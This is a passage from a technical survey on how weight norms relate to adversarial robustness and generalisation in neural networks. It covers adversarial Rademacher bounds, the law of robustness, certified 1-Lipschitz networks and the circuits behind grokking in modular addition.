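where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes. Suppose that w has a Euclidean length of at most W. Then ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√d for inputs with d coordinates, and the average of m random signs is typically about 1/√m. The attack therefore adds at most εW√d/√m to the Rademacher complexity. Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches up to a constant factor, so the dependence on dimension is unavoidable for this class.

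For 784-pixel images of length at most 10 and ε = 0.1, the extra term raises the upper bound from 10W/√m to 12.8W/√m. For ImageNet images, which have 150,528 coordinates, the extra term alone is about 39W/√m.

The √d appears because the limits on the adversary and the weights use different norms. If ‖w‖₁ is at most W, the extra term is εW/√m in any dimension. This is stricter than requiring ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, since a vector of Euclidean length W in 784 dimensions can have an ℓ₁ norm as large as 28W. The √d also disappears if the adversary's changes have Euclidean length at most ε, because they can then lower the score by at most ε‖w‖₂.

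For ReLU networks, Yin and colleagues prove that limiting the product of spectral norms to r leaves an adversarial Rademacher complexity of at least order

r · (‖X‖/m + ε√(d/m)),

where ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of the training inputs. The ordinary covering bound depends on dimension only through a logarithm. The lower bound describes the whole class, so it doesn't show that any particular trained network has a large gap.

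### Deep networks and the moving adversarial example

Upper bounds on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks took longer to prove. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) covered networks with one hidden layer. Other researchers bounded easier substitutes for the adversarial loss. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) proved the first bound for the adversarial loss itself in deep networks.

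The difficulty is that the covering and peeling arguments evaluate every network on the same training inputs. An adversary picks a different altered input for each network, so two similar networks might face quite different inputs. Xiao and colleagues show that one input is enough to compare them. Let a and b be the altered inputs that minimise the scores of networks f and g, and suppose that f(a) is at least g(b). Since a minimises f, f(a) is no larger than f(b). Therefore

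f(a) − g(b) ≤ f(b) − g(b),

and the right side evaluates both networks at b. If g(b) is the larger value, the same argument works at a.

This comparison point still changes from one pair of networks to the next, so covering the outputs on a fixed list of inputs doesn't work. Xiao and colleagues cover the weights instead, because networks with similar weights have similar outputs at every permitted input. For L layers of width h, inputs of length at most R and changes of Euclidean length at most ε, their bound has order

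(R + ε) · h · √(L·ln L) · F₁⋯F_L / √m,

where Fᵢ is the Frobenius norm of layer i. For a margin bound, one divides this by γ.

Covering the weights makes the bound depend on the number of weights again, since h√L is about the square root of that number. With five layers of width 1,000, 60,000 examples and R + ε = 10, the expression is about 116 even if the product of the Frobenius norms is only 1. Xiao and colleagues' lower bound, (R + ε)·F₁⋯F_L/√m, is 0.04 for the same network. The two differ by a factor of h·√(L·ln L), which may come from the proof rather than the problem.

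The size of the attack contributes little to this bound. If R is 10, allowing changes of length 0.5 raises R + ε by only 5%, far too little to explain a robust gap of 49 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues therefore attribute part of the gap to larger weight norms relative to the margin, but this explanation needs to be tested experimentally. Yi and colleagues note that the noisy-weights proof from the section on spectral norms also has adversarial versions.

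### The law of robustness

The bounds above assume a small norm and limit the robust error. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, instead show that the smallest Lipschitz constant a network can have while fitting its training data depends on its number of weights.

Their theorem assumes that:

- the network has p adjustable weights, whose size grows at most polynomially with m and d, and its output changes smoothly with them
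- the labels contain noise of variance σ² above zero, so the input doesn't fully determine the label
- the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of not too many sources that do.

A distribution of d-dimensional inputs satisfies isoperimetry if any function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on almost all inputs. If the Lipschitz constant is Λ, the probability that the function differs from its average by t or more must be at most 2·exp(−d·t²/(2cΛ²)), where c is a constant. Points drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius 1 and Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1 both satisfy this.

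Suppose that a network's mean squared error on the training data is below the noise level σ² by at least τ. With high probability, every such network then has

Λ ≥ (τ/σ) · √(m·d/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof starts with a single fixed function and random labels of +1 or −1. The function's average is at least 1 away from one of these two values, so by isoperimetry it reaches that value on a random input with probability at most about exp(−d/Λ²). If both labels are common, the function fits all m examples with probability at most about exp(−m·d/Λ²). A class with p weights behaves like a finite list of about exp(p) functions, up to logarithms in the exponent. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − m·d/Λ²), which is tiny unless Λ² is at least of order m·d/p.

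MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each. For a network with a million weights, √(m·d/p) is about 6.9. Lowering this to 1 takes about 47 million weights, or 784 for each image. The factor τ/σ can reduce the bound substantially, since τ can't exceed σ² and τ/σ is therefore at most σ. If σ² is 0.02, the lower limit for a network with a million weights is only about 1, even if it fits the noisy labels perfectly.

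The law can also be derived from a generalisation bound. For functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most Λ, Bubeck and Sellke bound the Rademacher complexity by about Λ·√(p/(m·d)), as long as the inputs come from few sources. In the MNIST example with Λ = 1, this is 0.15, whereas a bound based only on the number of weights, √(p/m), is 4.1, which is vacuous. A network that fits label noise has a large generalisation gap, so its complexity must be large, which requires a large Λ if p is fixed.

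In the version of the law for deep networks, p·ln B replaces p if the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most B, with any norm below 1 counted as 1. Without this limit on the norms, the general argument gives a factor of the depth instead of ln B. Pruning doesn't avoid the law, because a network with only s nonzero weights must satisfy the same inequality with s in place of p, up to a logarithmic factor.

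### What the law does not promise

Having enough weights makes a small Lipschitz constant possible, but the law doesn't imply that training will produce one. Bubeck and Sellke show that about m·d weights are enough by constructing a function with a smooth bump of the right sign at each training point. This function fits the data with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with m or d, but it only memorises the training points, because it is zero away from them.

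A large Lipschitz constant also doesn't imply that a typical input has an adversarial example nearby. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small, so the steep places can be extremely rare. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant doesn't apply if training stops when the error reaches the noise level, before the network fits the noise.

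The trade-off also doesn't hold for every measure of smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke point to earlier work showing that a two-layer network can have the smallest possible size and the smallest possible Barron norm at once. The Barron norm is closely related to the path norm, so the trade-off doesn't apply to every measure in the earlier sections.

The isoperimetry assumption about the inputs is hard to check on photographs. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that isoperimetry improves on the ordinary concentration inequality for bounded functions only when Λ is below √(d/c), which is 28 for 784 pixels and c = 1. If the inputs satisfy only a Poincaré inequality, which is a weaker condition, Bubeck and Sellke's argument gives a lower limit of order m√d/p, about 1.7 in the MNIST example. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) looks for versions of the result that don't need isoperimetry.

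Images also vary in fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. Bubeck and Sellke guess that the effective dimension of MNIST is between 15 and 150, so a smooth fit would need 10⁶ to 10⁷ weights. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at three million. The same reasoning gave 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ weights for ImageNet, at a time when robustly trained networks had 10⁸ to 10⁹. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative. The experiments measured robust test accuracy under changes in the max norm, whereas the law concerns training error and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

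Some limit on the size of the weights is necessary in general, because a single weight of unlimited size can encode a whole list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke exploit this in a three-layer network with an unusual activation function. The original conjecture, by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, concerned two-layer networks with no limit on the weights, and the 2021 theorem left it open. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses that case.

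### When smaller weights make a network fragile

A linear classifier with the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1 also has the largest possible distance between its boundary and the nearest training example. One might expect something similar of ReLU networks, because training them also favours small weights. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved that with logistic or exponential loss and infinitely small steps, once a ReLU network without skip connections or hidden biases fits its data well enough, the direction of its weights approaches a stationary point of the problem

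minimise the sum of squared weights, subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

The result also covers two-layer networks with biases. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the best solution.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that this preference can work against robustness in two-layer networks. Its introductory example has d training inputs, half labelled +1 and half labelled −1. Input i has the value √d in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. The example compares two networks, each with one unit per training input, and each unit's outgoing weight equals that input's label. In the first network, unit i computes ReLU(2xᵢ/√d − 1). In the second, it computes ReLU(xᵢ/√d). Both networks give every training example a margin of exactly 1.

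The table works out the example for d = 784, where every input has length 28.

| Quantity | With bias | Without bias |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights, after the best rescaling | 1,572 | 56 |
| Path norm, counting biases | 840 | 28 |
| Product of spectral norms | 2 | 1 |
| Certified radius from that product | 0.5 | 1 |
| Smallest change that brings the output to zero | 14 | 1.41 |

The network without biases has smaller norms and a larger certified radius, but an adversary can change its prediction with a perturbation one-tenth as long as the network with biases requires. Each training input lies at the threshold where the other units switch on. A small increase in all 392 coordinates with the opposite label turns on 392 units, and their small contributions add up. In the network with biases, the other units stay off until one of their coordinates exceeds 14.

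The true Lipschitz constants are also 2 and 1, so the looseness of the spectral product isn't the cause. The network with biases reaches its steepest slope only when every unit is on, which requires an input with norm above 392. Near a training input only one unit is on, and the slope is about 0.07. A global measure of steepness can't distinguish a steep slope near the data from one far away.

The general theorem covers networks of any width. It assumes that the training inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, that both labels are common, and that the number of examples, m, is small enough (about d if the inner products stay bounded, but only about √d, up to a logarithmic factor, for random inputs). Under these assumptions, in every network at a stationary point, a step of order √(d/m) along a single direction can flip the prediction on any training example. That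 direction is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. A sufficiently wide network could withstand changes of order √d on the same data.

Under the stationarity conditions, every unit's incoming weights are a combination of training inputs. Moving a positive example against the label-weighted sum of those inputs therefore lowers the input to every unit with a positive outgoing weight and raises the input to every unit with a negative one. This direction depends only on the data, so it works against any two-layer network that training might reach.

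Vardi and colleagues tested larger training sets on synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 coordinates. Even with d^1.5 examples, a single small perturbation changed the network's answers for all examples within 10% of the smallest margin. These examples made up at least 92% of the training set. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But they trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, much further than usual, and the labels were random, so there was no general pattern to learn.

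### Good test error without robustness

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) consider data that a network can learn. The inputs form k clusters, each with a single label and Gaussian noise around its centre. The centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. The training set needs only about k examples, up to logarithmic factors, but can be much larger.

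Under these conditions, training leads to a two-layer network with a small test error, however wide the network is. The same stationarity conditions imply that changing a new example by a distance much shorter than √d can alter the network's output, even though another two-layer network would withstand changes of order √d. The preference for small weights therefore prevents harmful overfitting but also makes the network fragile. Extra width, which the law of robustness requires for a smooth fit to noisy labels, doesn't prevent the fragility.

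If the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the theorem's stated condition requires more than a million input coordinates, even for two clusters with perpendicular centres. With less noise, the required number is much lower. Both papers treat only two-layer networks trained with infinitely small steps on unaltered data, so they don't cover adversarial training.

### Lazy training

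Frei and colleagues stress that their result concerns feature learning. Lazy training has a different source of fragility, the random starting weights. Vardi and colleagues describe several proofs that, for any fixed input to a random ReLU network, a small adversarial change exists. They object that trained networks are not random, but this objection is weaker for lazy training, where the weights stay close to their random starting values.

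A rough calculation for a wide two-layer network shows the effect. Suppose the incoming weights start as standard normal and the outgoing weights are ±1/√h, where h is the width. Before training, the output at an input of length 1 is typically about 0.7 in size, while its gradient with respect to the input has length √(d/2), where d is the number of input coordinates. For d = 784, that is about 20. If training moves the weights by a distance R and few units switch on or off, this gradient changes by at most R. With R = 5 its length is still at least about 15, so changing the input by a distance of 0.07 can remove a margin of 1.

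Starting from a network whose units cancel in pairs removes the random function, but the kernel solution can still be fragile. For m perpendicular training inputs of length 1, the kernel matrix from the section on the neural tangent kernel is ½ on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, so the learned function is f(x) = Σ 2yᵢK(x, xᵢ). For nearly perpendicular inputs, the kernel is about a quarter of their inner product. A step of length t in the direction −Σ yᵢxᵢ therefore lowers the score of a positive example by about t√m/2, which removes a margin of 1 when t is 2/√m. The perturbation in the theorem of Vardi and colleagues has the same direction and the same order of size relative to the input.

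The kernel norm does provide a robustness certificate for this linearised network. If two inputs of length 1 are a small angle θ apart, the learned function's values at those inputs differ by at most about the kernel norm times √(θ/π). With 784 perpendicular inputs, the kernel norm is about 40, which certifies robustness up to an angle of 0.002 radians. This is much smaller than the step of about 0.07 that the attack above needs.

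## Experiments on norms and adversarial robustness

A small norm relative to the margin guarantees some robustness, but ordinary training rarely produces a norm small enough for a useful guarantee. Some researchers therefore limit the norm during training and count how many test images they can certify as robust. Others train without a limit and compare the norm-based bound with the network's actual sensitivity. Others train many networks to resist attacks and check whether the norms predict which ones stay robust on new images. Limiting the norm during training has produced useful certificates, but norms computed after training have mostly been poor predictors of robustness.

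### Limiting the norm during training

Early methods reduced the spectral norms of the layers without fixing them exactly. In 2017, Yoshida and Miyato added a penalty on the spectral norms to the training loss. That year, Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks, which keep the rows of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular and their lengths close to 1, so that the matrix's spectral norm stays near 1. In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed Lipschitz-margin training, which also enlarges the margins. It computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and uses it to set the margin that each training example needs for a chosen certified radius.

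*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains why a useful robustness certificate needs both a known Lipschitz constant and large margins. Every standard network without attention has a Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after ordinary training, and the product of the layers' constants is usually a large overestimate. A better estimate would not be enough, because ordinary training does not push the decision boundary away from the training examples.

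Most current designs make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so no layer increases the distance between two inputs. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, which can be computed with a single forward pass.

A limit of 1 on each layer could still be loose if the layers shrank most changes. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. By comparison, large square matrices of random Gaussian numbers, scaled so that a typical vector keeps its length, each have a spectral norm of about 2. For 18 of them, the product of the norms is about 2¹⁸, or 262,144, but applying all 18 in turn stretches no vector by more than a factor of about 7, because they stretch different directions. For 18 orthogonal matrices, the product of the norms and the largest stretch are both exactly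 1.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build a large image classifier from orthogonal matrices. An ordinary gradient step would destroy the orthogonality, so they update each matrix by multiplying it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix (one that equals minus its own transpose). This exponential is always orthogonal. They compute only the first few terms of its series, which is accurate enough because each step is small. Once per pass through the data, they replace each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

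The other parts of the network also have to preserve length as far as possible. The ReLU shortens a vector by setting its negative entries to zero, so LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the rest unchanged. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions, and combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some of the channels.

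### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly, with a certificate that covers every change up to a stated size, called the radius. Hu and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy so far for 1-Lipschitz networks at most of the radii they test. All radii in the table are Euclidean lengths, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

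| Dataset | Weights | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The generated images are extra training data from a diffusion model. A 2021 design in the same comparison, trained without them, had a certified accuracy of 61.4% on CIFAR-10 at the smallest radius, so accuracy has since improved by about 12 percentage points.

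These radii are small. A radius of 36/255 allows an adversary to change a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 of a step each. On ImageNet, where an image usually has 150,528 values, even a radius of 1 allows only about 0.66 of a step each. Ordinary image files can't store changes smaller than one step, but an adversary could stay within the same radius by making larger changes to fewer pixels.

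Constrained networks lose the most ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. An unconstrained ResNet-18 classifies about 70% of the test images correctly with fewer than 12 million weights, but LipNeXt reaches only 57% with two billion. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each ImageNet radius, and accuracy fell by another 16 percentage points when they trained for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255. On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt is only a few points behind good unconstrained networks, but it has hundreds of millions of weights and needs the generated images.

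How the norm is limited seems to matter less than one might expect. With generated images, seven earlier methods had certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% on CIFAR-10 at the smallest radius. Six of them build the limit into the layers. The seventh, which reached 78.1%, instead adds a penalty on the Lipschitz bound to the training loss, similar to the 2017 penalty on spectral norms.

A limit on the Lipschitz constant also doesn't prevent overfitting. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million weights without adding data, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Both networks have the same Lipschitz limit, so it can't explain the fall in certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the small training set and use the generated images to counter it.

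On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 did raise certified accuracy at radius 1, from 22.9% to 30.0%. This is consistent with the law of robustness, according to which a smooth fit needs many weights, but it isn't a direct test of that law.

Randomised smoothing, the main alternative, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and returns the class the network predicts most often. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes it and Lipschitz networks as the state of the art for changes measured in Euclidean distance. Smoothing works with any classifier, but Brau and colleagues point out that its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and greater confidence requires more computation.

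These guarantees are harder to extend to transformers because the Lipschitz constant of attention is difficult to control. LipNeXt has some features of the transformer's overall layout but omits attention, whereas the 2025 transformers with enforced Lipschitz constants, described in the section on path norms, include it.

### Comparing the bound with the actual slope

If training doesn't limit the layer product, it can be far above the network's real sensitivity. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so the constant is not a practical substitute. But researchers can compare the layer product with the steepest slope they find at any input, which is a lower bound on the constant.

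The ResNet-18 from the path-norm section shows how large the difference can be. Its path norm is 1.3 × 10³⁰, which limits the total change in its 1,000 class scores per unit change in each input coordinate. Preparing an image in 32-bit arithmetic rounds each coordinate by roughly 10⁻⁷. If the slopes at that image added up to the path norm, rounding alone would move a typical class score by about 3 × 10¹⁷, even though random rounding errors mostly cancel.

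But the largest margin on any training image is only about 30, and the network classifies most images correctly despite the rounding. Its slopes near real images must therefore be at least 16 orders of magnitude below the path norm. This is a rough lower bound on the discrepancy, and the network could be steeper far from the data. In a plain network with one output, the product of the corresponding layer norms is at least as large as the path norm, so using it instead would not reduce the discrepancy.

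For a 1-Lipschitz network with two classes, the bound on the slope can be close to the actual slope. If the network's score is positive for one class and negative for the other, the size of the score can't exceed the distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues explain that the two are equal near the boundary if the score is smooth there and its gradient has length exactly 1. The size of the score, which is the certificate, then equals the length of the smallest successful attack.

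### Random labels under adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the training images at each step and trains the network on the altered versions. It doesn't directly limit any norm, and it doesn't guarantee robustness, because attacks only approximate the worst permitted change. The robust generalisation gap can be large, so researchers have tested whether norms predict it.

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) repeated the random-label experiment with adversarial training. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value. Such a change can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about 12 times the smallest certified radius in the table above. The most common form of adversarial training, which uses only attacked images, failed to fit random labels. TRADES, which fits the unaltered images and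 penalises changes in the network's predictions under attack, reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images even with random labels.

Dong and colleagues then compared networks they had trained with different combinations of weight decay, dropout and data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images). The robust gap was 48 to 62 percentage points with true labels and 69 to 99 points with random labels. A norm that explained this difference would be higher for the networks trained on random labels.

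Neither the product of spectral norms nor the sum of the magnitudes of all weights, each divided by the margin, reliably separated networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random labels. Some networks trained on random labels had lower values than networks trained on true ones. The curvature of the loss with respect to the inputs failed in the same way. Flatness of the loss with respect to the weights was more reliable.

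This result contrasts with the 2017 experiment by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, in which random labels raised all four norm measures after ordinary training. Incomplete fitting of the random labels may be part of the reason. In four of Dong and colleagues' six random-label settings, accuracy on attacked training images was only 70% to 92%, and a network that memorises fewer labels might need smaller weights. But the spectral product appears in the theoretical bounds on robust error, and even in this extreme comparison it was not consistently higher with random labels.

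The same experiment uses weight decay as a crude intervention on the norm. For true labels, adding weight decay alone reduced the robust gap from 62.2 to 60.6 points, while adding data augmentation alone reduced it to 51.7 points.

### Ranking 1,344 networks

*Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023) compared far more networks. Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 of them on CIFAR-10, using three residual architectures and either ordinary training or one of three kinds of adversarial training. They also varied the batch size, optimiser, number of attack steps, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. They tested every network with a ten-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Robust gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks withstood the attack on every training image, but none did so on more than about 65% of test images.

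Kim and colleagues computed 17 measures based on weights, margins, smoothness, flatness and gradients. The table shows Kendall's tau between measures and the robust gap. For the second column, they compared only networks with the same architecture and averaged the results. For the third, they grouped networks by average loss on attacked training images, to compare networks that fitted the training data about equally well.

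| Measure | All networks | Same architecture | Similar loss on attacked training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Distance from initialisation | 0.18 | 0.32 | −0.11 |
| Path norm (L2) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Size of the gradient with respect to the input | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| Loss on attacked training images | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.12 |

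The spectral product was close to useless throughout. The Frobenius product and the distance from initialisation worked better within one architecture than across architectures, because larger networks have much larger norms regardless of their robustness. The logarithm of the Frobenius product was between about 50 and 100 for ResNet-18 and between 140 and 200 for a Wide ResNet. If these are natural logarithms, the products differ by a factor of at least 10¹⁷.

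The path norm was the best of the weight norms, ordering about two thirds of the pairs correctly among the 1,344 networks. For networks with a loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images, its tau rose to 0.63, which corresponds to ordering about 82% of pairs correctly.

Much of this success may simply reflect how closely each network fits its training data. The loss on attacked training images had a tau of −0.78, so networks with a lower loss usually had a larger gap. Jiang and colleagues had reduced this problem by stopping every network at the same training loss. Kim and colleagues could not easily do so, because their kinds of adversarial training minimise different losses. When they compared networks with similar losses instead, the path norm's tau fell from 0.35 to 0.25, and the other weight norms had taus close to zero.

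They also used linear regression to predict the gap from the loss on attacked training images and a second measure. For the more robust networks, the regression explained 87% or 88% of the variation when the second measure was a weight norm or the number of weights. It explained at least 86% whichever second measure they used, so the norms added little.

A small robust gap doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy. Kim and colleagues also compared the measures with robust accuracy on test images, and the tau values of the four weight norms were all between −0.15 and 0.10. A direct measurement of how much the output changes near the training images was a better guide than any of the four norms, with a tau of −0.40, meaning that networks with smaller local changes tended to be more robust.

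No measure worked consistently across training settings. For example, when only the number of attack steps varied, the path norm's average tau was 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.92. The study used residual networks and a fairly weak attack for its main results. Kim and colleagues checked more than 100 published robust networks from the RobustBench collection. The path norm's overall tau was only 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100. Among networks with the same architecture, it was 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on CIFAR-100.

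### Why a limit works better than a measurement

The layer product equals the network's true Lipschitz constant multiplied by a looseness factor. Suppose one network has a Lipschitz constant of 5 and a looseness factor of a million, and another has a constant of 50 and a looseness factor of 10,000. Their layer products are 5 million and 500,000, so the first network's product is ten times larger even though its true constant is ten times smaller. If looseness varies more between networks than the true constant does, ranking networks by layer product mostly reflects looseness.

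Architecture and training method can both change the looseness. Zhang and Louis changed the path norm by about six orders of magnitude by switching optimisers, with little effect on the test error. Orthogonal layers keep the looseness small from the start, so any increase in the margins during training directly gives a larger certified radius. In unconstrained training, the product of the layers' norms can grow along with the margins, so larger margins may not improve the certificate.

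Using a norm to certify robustness is also easier than using it to rank networks. The certificate for a test image follows from that image's margin and the limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, without any bound on the generalisation gap. Researchers then count how many test images have large enough certificates. In a ranking study, a single number calculated from the weights and training data has to predict how networks will differ in performance on new images.

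1-Lipschitz networks all have the same Lipschitz bound, but their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 vary widely because their margins differ. Their success therefore doesn't show that differences in norm explain differences in robustness. These networks don't isolate the effect of the norm either, since LipNeXt also uses different layers, a different activation function and a loss designed to increase the certified radius.

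*Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) estimated the actual distance from images to the decision boundary for a public collection of 550 trained image classifiers, and found that on most tasks even this distance did not predict test accuracy. The nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which real images hardly vary, such as a change to the black border around a handwritten digit. Measuring the distance only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most predicted test accuracy much better. An adversary can also change an image in all the other directions, so a network can classify new images accurately and still be easy to attack.

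## Norms and readable structure in small trained networks

Networks with very different arrangements of weights can have the same norm. For example, two networks can each have two inputs, two ReLU units and outgoing weights of 1. In the first, the units have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each unit depends on one input. Rotating this layer by 45 degrees gives the second network, whose units have incoming weights (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each unit depends on both inputs.

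| Measure | One input per unit | Both inputs mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of the hidden layer | 1 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm of the hidden layer | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| L2 path norm | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Path norm (L1) | 2 | 2.83 |

Rotating a matrix doesn't change its spectral or Frobenius norm, so neither norm depends on whether the units line up with the inputs. The L1 path norm does depend on this, because it adds the magnitudes of individual weights, which change with the choice of axes. On its own, a norm can favour the first layer over the second only if it depends on the axes in this way.

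Even then, a low path norm doesn't guarantee readable units. Incoming weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) also give a path norm of 2, although both units mix the inputs. If the meaningful quantities in a task were the sum and difference of the inputs, the second network would be the readable one, despite its higher path norm.

The two networks also compute different functions, so which one training finds depends on both the labels and the norm. A norm that does not depend on the choice of axes might still lead to readable units if the task favours particular axes. Researchers have looked for this effect in small tasks whose solutions they can work out completely.

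### The circuit for modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. With 113 hours numbered from 0, 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task and worked out how it computes the answer. The network has one attention layer followed by 512 ReLU units, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon fitted all the training pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

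The trained network turns numbers into angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine. The attention layer and the ReLU units combine these values using the identity

cos(s + t) = cos s · cos t − sin s · sin t

and the corresponding one for the sine, which gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. The score of each possible answer c is then a weighted sum of terms of the form

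cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The network uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Using several frequencies helps because a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one at a single frequency. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14. If all five frequencies have equal weight, that answer's total score is 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

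Nanda and colleagues tested this description by measuring the units' outputs and by changing the network. For 433 of the 512 units, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the unit's output. Keeping only the components of the scores at the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The units' outputs carry the sines and cosines in ten directions, and removing those directions made the network perform worse than uniform guessing.

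The weight norm fell as this circuit formed. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. The circuit developed over the next 8,000 passes, while the sum of squared weights fell smoothly and the test loss stayed flat. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the sum fell sharply, the network lost its memorised answers and the test loss dropped. Nanda and colleagues attribute these changes to weight decay, because the completed circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does.

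Nanda and colleagues found that grokking took much longer with weaker weight decay, and that these networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between norm and structure, because they varied the penalty on the weights directly. But weight decay also alters every step of training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the final norm.

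### Larger outputs from smaller weights

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) developed this explanation into a theory with testable predictions. In this theory, a circuit is efficient if it produces large class scores with a small weight norm. Cross-entropy rewards larger scores and weight decay penalises larger weights, so training with both should strengthen the more efficient circuit. Efficiency is closely related to the ratio of margin to norm, but applies to part of a network instead of the whole.

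The theory predicts that the relative efficiency of the two circuits depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it should need larger weights as the training set grows. A circuit that follows the general rule already gives the right answer on new examples and shouldn't need to change. Memorising should therefore be more efficient for very small training sets, and the general circuit above some critical size.

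To measure memorisation separately, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels. To measure the general solution, they used large training sets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the class scores came from the trigonometric components. The weight norm needed for a given class score rose with the number of examples in the memorising networks but stayed flat in the general ones. The results varied considerably between random seeds, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the general ones for the same class score.

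Norm-based generalisation bounds shrink more slowly, or even grow, if the norm rises with the size of the training set, as it did in Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST networks. In modular addition, the general solution can stay the same as training examples are added, so its norm need not rise.

Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network could lose its general solution. They trained networks on all the pairs and then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero. As the theory predicts, this size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, because the strength doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient. The subset contained no new examples, so learning something new didn't cause the loss of accuracy.

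Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs each, and at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on new pairs after a delay. In one example, the final accuracy was 83%.

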